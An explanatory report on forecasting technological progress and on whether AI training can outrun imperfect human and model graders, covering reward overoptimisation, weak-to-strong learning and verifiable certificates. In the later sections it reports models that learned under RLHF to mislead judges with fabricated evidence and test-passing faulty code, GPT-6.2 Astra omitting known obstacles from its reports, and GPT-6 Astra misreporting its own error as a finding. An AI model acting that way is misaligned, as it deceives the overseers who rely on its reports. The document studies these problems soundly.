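For sixty years, drug research produced less and less for each dollar. According to Jack Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved by the US regulator per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Scannell, who had studied the industry as an investment analyst, and several colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012. Eroom is Moore backwards, after Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

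Regulators kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, but drug companies spent far more to get each one. This is odd because many of their tools had become much cheaper and better. Over the same period, the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing, and laboratories learned to screen huge collections of chemicals automatically.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth goes through the 2012 paper's four explanations and asks Scannell to reconsider them. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Drug companies have to improve on good old drugs whose patents have expired, which is like having to write songs better than the Beatles' when the Beatles' records are free. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. The second is that regulators became more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that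 caused severe birth defects, and rarely relaxed a rule once they had made it. The third is that companies got used to answering problems with more money and staff. The fourth is that they overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in people.

Scannell still thinks these are broadly right for the years up to 2010, but now puts more weight on the quality of the early tests. About 90% of projects fail when tested in people, and presumably nearly all of them had worked in mice or cell cultures. Scannell uses the term "predictive validity" for how well a test ranks candidates in the order that results in human patients would. In the interview, Lubroth cites Scannell's finding that raising the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates.

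A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a laboratory tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the top score. If scores and real effects both follow a bell curve, the winner's expected real effect is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between scores and real effects. The expected top score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000.

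| Correlation of test with real effect | Candidates tested | Expected real effect of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.75 |

Cheap screening moved companies from the first row to the second, but if the tests were getting worse at the same time, the companies could easily have lost everything they gained. Scannell thinks this is what happened. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found good drugs for those diseases. Once those drugs became cheap generics, there was little money in looking for more, so research shifted towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the tests predict poorly. A company that pays for a better test also has trouble profiting from it, because once its early human trials reveal which biological mechanism works, competitors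 can pursue it too.

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell's essay describes a modest uptick since then, and in the later interview Scannell says drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat. Approvals have about doubled, but the average new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies turned to rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Researchers can now build good tests for those diseases, so the improvement fits Scannell's explanation.

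Other measures also show drug research becoming less productive. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which reviews the consultancy's yearly study of large drug companies, reports that the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The companies' return on research fell from 10.1% to a low of 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the class behind the new obesity treatments, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) uses the accounts of 200 companies and data from more than 80,000 trials. It puts the cost above $3.5 billion per new drug and finds no lasting turnaround, largely because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

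Even so, anyone who extended Eroom's law from 2010 would have wrongly predicted that the number of drugs per dollar would fall by two thirds over the next fifteen years.

### Plateaus that ended

Between 1970 and 2000, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit showed no clear downward trend and averaged roughly $18,500. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, brought it down to about $2,700. This first big drop came mostly from cheaper manufacturing, although people often credit reusable rockets. SpaceX was advertising prices near that level before it first landed a booster in December 2015. The Space Shuttle was largely reusable, yet it cost around $50,000 per kilogram because each flight needed so much repair work. Reuse later let SpaceX fly far more often, with more than 130 launches in 2024.

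Neural networks were stuck for longer. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one in 1958, and by the end of the 1980s researchers had the main training method and the type of network that later worked best on images. But for most of the next twenty years other methods did as well or better, and many researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a yearly photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%.

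AlexNet's basic design was not new. Unlike earlier researchers, its makers had 1.2 million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train on them. The bottleneck had been data and computing power rather than the method, and no one could have seen that from a chart of the field's results in 2005.

Sometimes a new technology does little for productivity until people reorganise their work around it. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell repeats an example from David Shaywitz about American factories, which at first replaced their one huge steam engine with one huge electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity hardly changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many drug companies are now using AI the way those factories first used electricity.

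### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

Forecasters often describe a technology that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off with the logistic curve. Its equation is

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Here *y* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial relative growth rate. Dividing by *y* gives the relative growth rate at any moment, r(1 − y/K), which is how fast the technology is improving in percentage terms. This rate falls as *y* approaches *K*, so in principle one can estimate the ceiling from how much growth has slowed.

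In practice, a ceiling has almost no visible effect on growth until late. Suppose a technology has reached a level of 5. If its ceiling is 100, it is growing at 0.95*r*; if its ceiling is 1,000, it is growing at 0.995*r*. A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the growth rate by less than 5%. The next table shows both cases from that point on, with *r* set so that the technology would double every year if it had no ceiling.

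| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 4 | 46 | 74 | 80 |
| 5 | 63 | 139 | 160 |

With perfect measurements, a forecaster could tell the columns apart after a year. But METR could only place the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 within a thirteenfold range. With errors anywhere near that size, the lower ceiling would become obvious only around year 4 or 5, when the technology was already about halfway to it. In year 4, growth toward a ceiling of 1,000 would still look much like growth with no ceiling.

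The equation also assumes that the ceiling, *K*, is constant. A forecaster who fitted it to propeller aircraft in 1940 might have estimated the ceiling for propellers accurately and still been wrong about how fast later aircraft would fly. People aren't good at predicting the successor technology either. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that MIT's Technology Review did poorly at predicting breakthroughs.

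### The record of technology forecasts

Since ceilings are hard to estimate, many forecasters just extend the trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well this works on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted a formula to the costs up to some past date, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs after that date.

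They tried six formulas. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The results were close because production usually grows exponentially, and the two laws then give nearly the same answer. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that when one of these two laws misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

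A third formula, which combined the two laws, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable parts can follow chance variations in past costs more closely, but this doesn't improve its forecasts.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 25 times the bottom for 2030.

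Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this growth in error. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that every year it moves by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m term comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that grows every year. With five years of data, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

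The team checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. For solar modules, which have a longer record, the method gives a typical error of about a factor of two after ten years.

If levelling off were common, these forecasts should have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at longer horizons, but they had less data for those. Some forecasts have been too pessimistic. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and formulas underestimated how fast costs would fall. Solar modules sold for around $0.10 per watt in 2024, less than half the price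 that Farmer and Lafond's trend implied.

The test covers 53 of an original 66 technologies, leaving out 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. Experts underestimated its cost in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades. The test therefore shows how well one can forecast technologies that did keep improving, which makes the forecasting record look better than it would have at the time.

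### S-curves fitted to AI

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had concluded that the horizon was growing exponentially and that any turning point was far off. The logistic curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

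That comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge. They measured error in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. A 10% miss is 16 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon, but only 0.4 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. Squaring the errors makes the first count 1,600 times as much as the second, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models.

The simple S-curve also failed quickly. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed turning point, had a horizon of a little over two hours, so the curve's ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at about twelve hours. METR had revised its tasks by then and the estimate is very uncertain, but it is far above that ceiling.

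Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, so that improvements in reasoning can sustain growth as the base model levels off. They proved that a product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens, as happened with aircraft engines. They estimate the turning point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would then level off.

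This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May, so the plot can't show which is more accurate. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no such slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year, which is hard to reconcile with base models having levelled off. But Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* supports them on that. It reports that four reasonable growth curves fit the time horizons about equally well but give very different forecasts.

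The tasks used to measure progress can also make a trend appear to bend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who saw the horizon rise quickly through that range and then slow down might report a turning point even if the systems had improved at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

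### Which cases resemble AI?

AI's closest equivalent to the Carnot limit is the irreducible part of the pretraining loss, but its value is unknown, and knowing it wouldn't tell us the limit on what a model can do. AI could level off as Concorde did if customers won't pay for the next model, though a given level of AI ability gets much cheaper within a year or two, and supersonic seats never did. The move in late 2024 from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning looks a lot like the move from faster clock speeds to parallel chips.

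Drug discovery may be the most worrying comparison. Drug companies became very good at producing candidate drugs but no better at predicting which would work, and they tackled the diseases with good tests first, leaving those without. AI developers have likewise made their fastest gains on work that computers can check. But a drug trial takes years and puts patients at risk, while a developer can often find out within hours whether a program runs. The comparison is closest for work such as long-term planning, where results take years.

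There are enough cases to support almost any conclusion. One can cite Concorde to argue that AI will level off, or computer chips to argue that it won't. The answer also depends on the date and the measure chosen. In 2005, both rocket launches and neural networks would have seemed to have leveled off for good. Solar cells seem to have stagnated if judged by their efficiency, but their price has fallen enormously.

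Large samples such as Farmer and Lafond's are a better guide than single stories, even with the 13 technologies missing. They suggest that a trend that has held for some years will probably hold for a few more, but that forecast errors grow quickly after that. The errors are likely to be larger than usual for AI, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. On their fitted line, a technology whose costs fall by 10% a year typically strays from its trend by about 10% in any year, and one that improves five times as fast strays by about 40%.

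## Can a system be trained past the people who grade it?

Training pushes a model toward whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong, so how far a model can surpass human ability depends partly on where the score comes from.

### Imitation

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text the way its human authors did. A perfect imitator of one chess player would make the same mistakes as that player and play exactly as well. But a model learns from many people, and their mistakes can partly cancel out.

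Suppose that in a chess position 60% of players find the best move, 25% choose a poor one and 15% choose a different poor one. A program that imitated the whole group exactly would pick moves in those proportions, so it would choose a poor move 40% of the time. Developers can change the proportions with a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one.

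| Temperature | Best move | First poor move | Second poor move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted on it. Voting can lead to better play than any single player's if the players tend to make different mistakes.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that low temperatures can have this effect, then tested it on chess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them, and the team attributed this to less variety in the better players' moves.

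Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for a trap, lowering the temperature makes the model choose the same bad move almost every time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outdo the people it imitates. One is the cancelling of errors, which the paper calls "skill denoising". In skill selection, the model learns whom to imitate on each question, so it can write about contracts like a lawyer and about hives like a beekeeper. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. The researchers simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of variety in the training data helped a model surpass them. Skill generalization has no obvious limit, but experiments on an artificial network of facts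 can't show how far it would go with real text.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist reporting the result of an experiment only has to copy it down, while a model predicting that result before reading it has to know some chemistry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). It implies that human ability doesn't limit how well a model could predict text, but it doesn't establish how much ability beyond the human level training will produce.

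### Imperfect graders

People can often judge answers they couldn't have produced, so developers ask them to compare pairs of answers from a model. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too far against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those, and scored the results with the gold standard. The gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell, even though the scores from the imperfect reward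 models kept rising.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The formula for this method is

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives the following:

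| Distance moved, *d* | Gain, αd | Loss from the grader's errors, βd² | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and then falls, and by d = 10 the answers are no better than the original model's. A better grader would help, though quality still peaks for any β above zero. If β were 0.05, the peak would move to d = 10 and quality there would be 5, twice as high as before.

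Returns diminish well before the peak. Because *d* is a square root, doubling the early gain takes four times as much divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of only about 2.4, and reaching 5 would take around 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher *d* because it changes the model itself. Its formula is d(α − β log d), in which the grader's errors build up more slowly but still eventually outweigh the gains.

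The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, though a simple quadratic in *d* fit them about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use that work to calculate how many extra human judgements it would take to move the peak by a given amount.

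More recent experiments suggest that quality doesn't always fall. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had a search program look for a four-step arithmetic program that turned given inputs into given outputs. A verifier ran each candidate and counted the correct outputs. A grader predicted that score from surface features, such as which operations were next to each other. With one candidate to choose from, both got about 8% of outputs right. With 2,048 candidates, the verifier's choice got 83% right, while the grader's got 10%, down from a peak at around 512 candidates.

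In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, a weak grader's results levelled off instead of collapsing. A stronger grader's results were still improving at 4,096 candidates, the most the researchers tried, but were only 59% as good as the verifier's at that point.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested real language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote programs, which it and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged without running them. Haiku's choices were 84% as good as the verifier's with two candidates and 73% as good with 32. Sonnet's fell only from 86% to 82%, which could have been chance. The programs were honest attempts, not efforts to trick the judges, but a grader choosing from many candidates tends to pick one it has overrated. Among 32 attempts at a problem, Haiku's largest overestimate was on average 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

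Training against a fixed reward model did more damage, lowering the true score by 90% while the reward model's scores climbed. When the researchers kept correcting the reward model with real test results for 10% of the answers, the true score ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. These are small experiments, but they suggest that developers can postpone the peak in the true score by updating the grader as the model learns, if they have some reliable results to update it with.

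People make exploitable mistakes too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge models' answers to questions about a long text or their solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to make up or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty code that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

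Those were small models, and the judges were in a hurry, but current systems show similar signs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Both are what we would expect from training on imperfect graders, though neither observation shows that such training was the cause.

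### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can sometimes do better than its teacher's answers. Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in the role of the human teacher. They had a model of about GPT-2's ability label examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. They then measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training had recovered:

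(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, and GPT-4 trained on correct labels would score 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks with the widest gap, training on the teacher's labels alone recovered about a quarter of it. When the team also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, it recovered nearly 80%. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chat answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

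GPT-4 could outperform its teacher because it already had most of the ability it needed from pretraining, and the labels mainly specified which task to do. This is encouraging for developers who want to draw out ability that a model already has, but it is weaker evidence that training can create new ability. GPT-4's training data included plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do.

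*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), a later paper, is less encouraging. It found that student models learn more from weak teachers whose knowledge differs from their own, but that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. As with the chess players, errors don't cancel if everyone makes the same ones. The paper also found that model graders favour models similar to themselves.

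### Learning from a verifier

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned the board game Go without any human games. It started with a randomly initialized neural network that took a position and estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Before each move, the program used those estimates to explore about 1,600 possible continuations and find a better move than the network's first guess. It played whole games against itself this way, and the rules of Go determined the winner. It then adjusted the network to bring its first guesses closer to the moves found by searching and its predictions closer to the actual results. Each improved network made the next round of searching better.

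After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate expert players. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

The verifier never made a mistake, so the program had no errors to exploit. The program also always had an opponent of its own strength. A player who always loses to champions or always beats beginners learns little from the results.

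Language models don't get well-matched opponents automatically. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and the procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 out of 16 attempts about 98% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, with harder ones as it improves.

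In formal mathematics, a computer can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. Reddy and Karmakar recount that DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems that a program had translated into formal language, while the proof checker Lean checked its attempts. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

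### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Some researchers think that training of this kind mostly helps a language model find answers it could already have found by trying many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

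| Attempts per problem | Average success before training | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training appears to make the model eight times better when it is allowed one try, but to halve its range when it is allowed 500.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made good answers more likely without adding new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new ones.

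One objection is that a model with enough attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in the American mathematics contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft counted only attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and by that measure the trained models beat the base models at any number of attempts. But guessing can't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues had read a sample of the models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases, and few programs pass a set of tests by luck.

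Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it was given. It improved most on the tasks where the base model had been weakest.

Mathematical results from 2026 are a harder test of Yue and colleagues' view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI also produced an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Naam, otherwise sceptical of forecasts of runaway progress, counts this proof as evidence of narrow superintelligence in areas where computers can check the work.

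The shorter version of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 76,000 lines long. If a base model had a 99.9% chance of getting each line right, it would write the whole proof correctly in about one attempt in 10^33. It makes little sense to say that a model can find a proof if it would succeed that rarely, since a program that typed random letters would also succeed with enough attempts.

So whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out ability the model already has matters less as tasks get longer. Even if it only makes good steps more likely, that can be enough to take a model past every living mathematician. But the results of 2026 don't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. OpenAI's base models were also getting much better at predicting text, and a model that can run a proof checker as it works doesn't have to get every line right the first time.

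### From checkable tasks to other work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way mathematics and code can. This may not matter much if training on mathematics and code also makes models better at other tasks. If the training doesn't carry over, AI could be far above human ability in some fields and remain near it in others.

Some evidence suggests that skills carry over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. A general improvement in reasoning or vision could explain the gain, but that improvement may not have come from training on checkable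 tasks.

AI agents still seem to do best where checking is easy. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks they are strongest on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It also cites METR's guesses about why agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's own tasks. One is that MirrorCode gives them an exact, checkable specification, and another is that AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. These explanations are hard to separate because companies train most on what they can check.

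*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks also favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them.

Epoch AI tried to get around this by testing models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that the company could hand over the task. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

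Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A software test would probably have missed this, because the code ran and only the conclusion was wrong.

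In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet the two models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer.

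The November results don't look like a plateau. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. The scores may understate progress, because Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. But the tasks come from one small organisation whose work is mostly research about AI, which may be more familiar to models than other work, such as running a hotel.

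The Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, also shows rapid improvement from a low base. It gives models real freelance projects and measures how often a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Performance on such work is still rising, though it remains far behind performance in mathematics.

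### Rubrics and model graders

Developers can also use rubrics for training. They ask a model grader whether an answer meets each item on a list, instead of whether the answer is good. For medical advice, the list might include mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and telling the patient when to call an ambulance. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found that training with rubrics improved results on a set of health questions by up to about 30% compared with asking the grader for a single overall mark.

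Training a model against a rubric works only as well as the rubric. In June 2026, the benchmark AA-Briefcase gave models long office projects with thousands of emails, messages and other files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. If the person writing a training rubric misses such details too, the model gets no reward for finding them.

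Grading gets harder as models improve. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of rubric-based training, argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from graders that can't tell excellent answers from merely good ones. People can usually explain why a decent business plan is better than a bad one, but they may struggle to explain what would make a plan better than the best one anyone has written.

Developers also can't simply hand the grading to the models. In Epoch AI's November study, models rated their own output above better human work. A developer who used such a model as a grader would train the next model away from the better work.

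The remaining option is to wait and see what happens. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a company that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments planned to build. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues. The company's income would be a fairly good verifier, but it takes a year to arrive, and even then one company's result is weak evidence of whether the idea was good, because it depends partly on luck.

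Developers can at least choose which results to wait for. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments with small programs, 150 real results for the candidates the grader rated highest improved it more than 1,500 results for randomly chosen candidates did. The grader's mistakes did the most harm among those top-rated candidates. The advantage disappeared with a much weaker grader on real code, because its top-rated candidates were hardly better than random picks.

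## How can anyone check an answer that nobody can follow?

Waiting for real-world results is slow, but some answers come with evidence that anyone can check in minutes. Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that no pupil has two at once. There are 10^40 ways to assign the exams to slots, so finding one that works may take a long search. But anyone can check a finished timetable by looking for clashes between pairs of exams, and there are only 780 pairs.

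The finished timetable is a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes an answer much quicker to check than to find. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers always have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Even if an AI system became far better than people at solving these problems, a school secretary could still check its work.

"No" answers are usually harder to check. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would show, in general, that no clash-free timetable exists, although some cases are easy, such as when one pupil takes 11 exams and there are only 10 slots. It is also hard to check that something is the best. A delivery company can measure a route through 1,000 towns, but the measurement doesn't rule out a shorter one. In chess, a claim that White can force a win in 20 moves covers every reply Black might make. With 30 legal replies each time,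 that is about 3.5 × 10^29 lines of play.

People can sometimes confirm that an answer is wrong even when they couldn't confirm that it was right. A reader who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes the lemma on page 31. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a field "witness-admitting" if people can confirm an error there by looking at a small part of the answer. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, but matters of taste don't. Even in fields that qualify, failing to find an error doesn't prove that the answer is right.

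### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but it can be too long for people to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form a computer could check. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 years of human labour.

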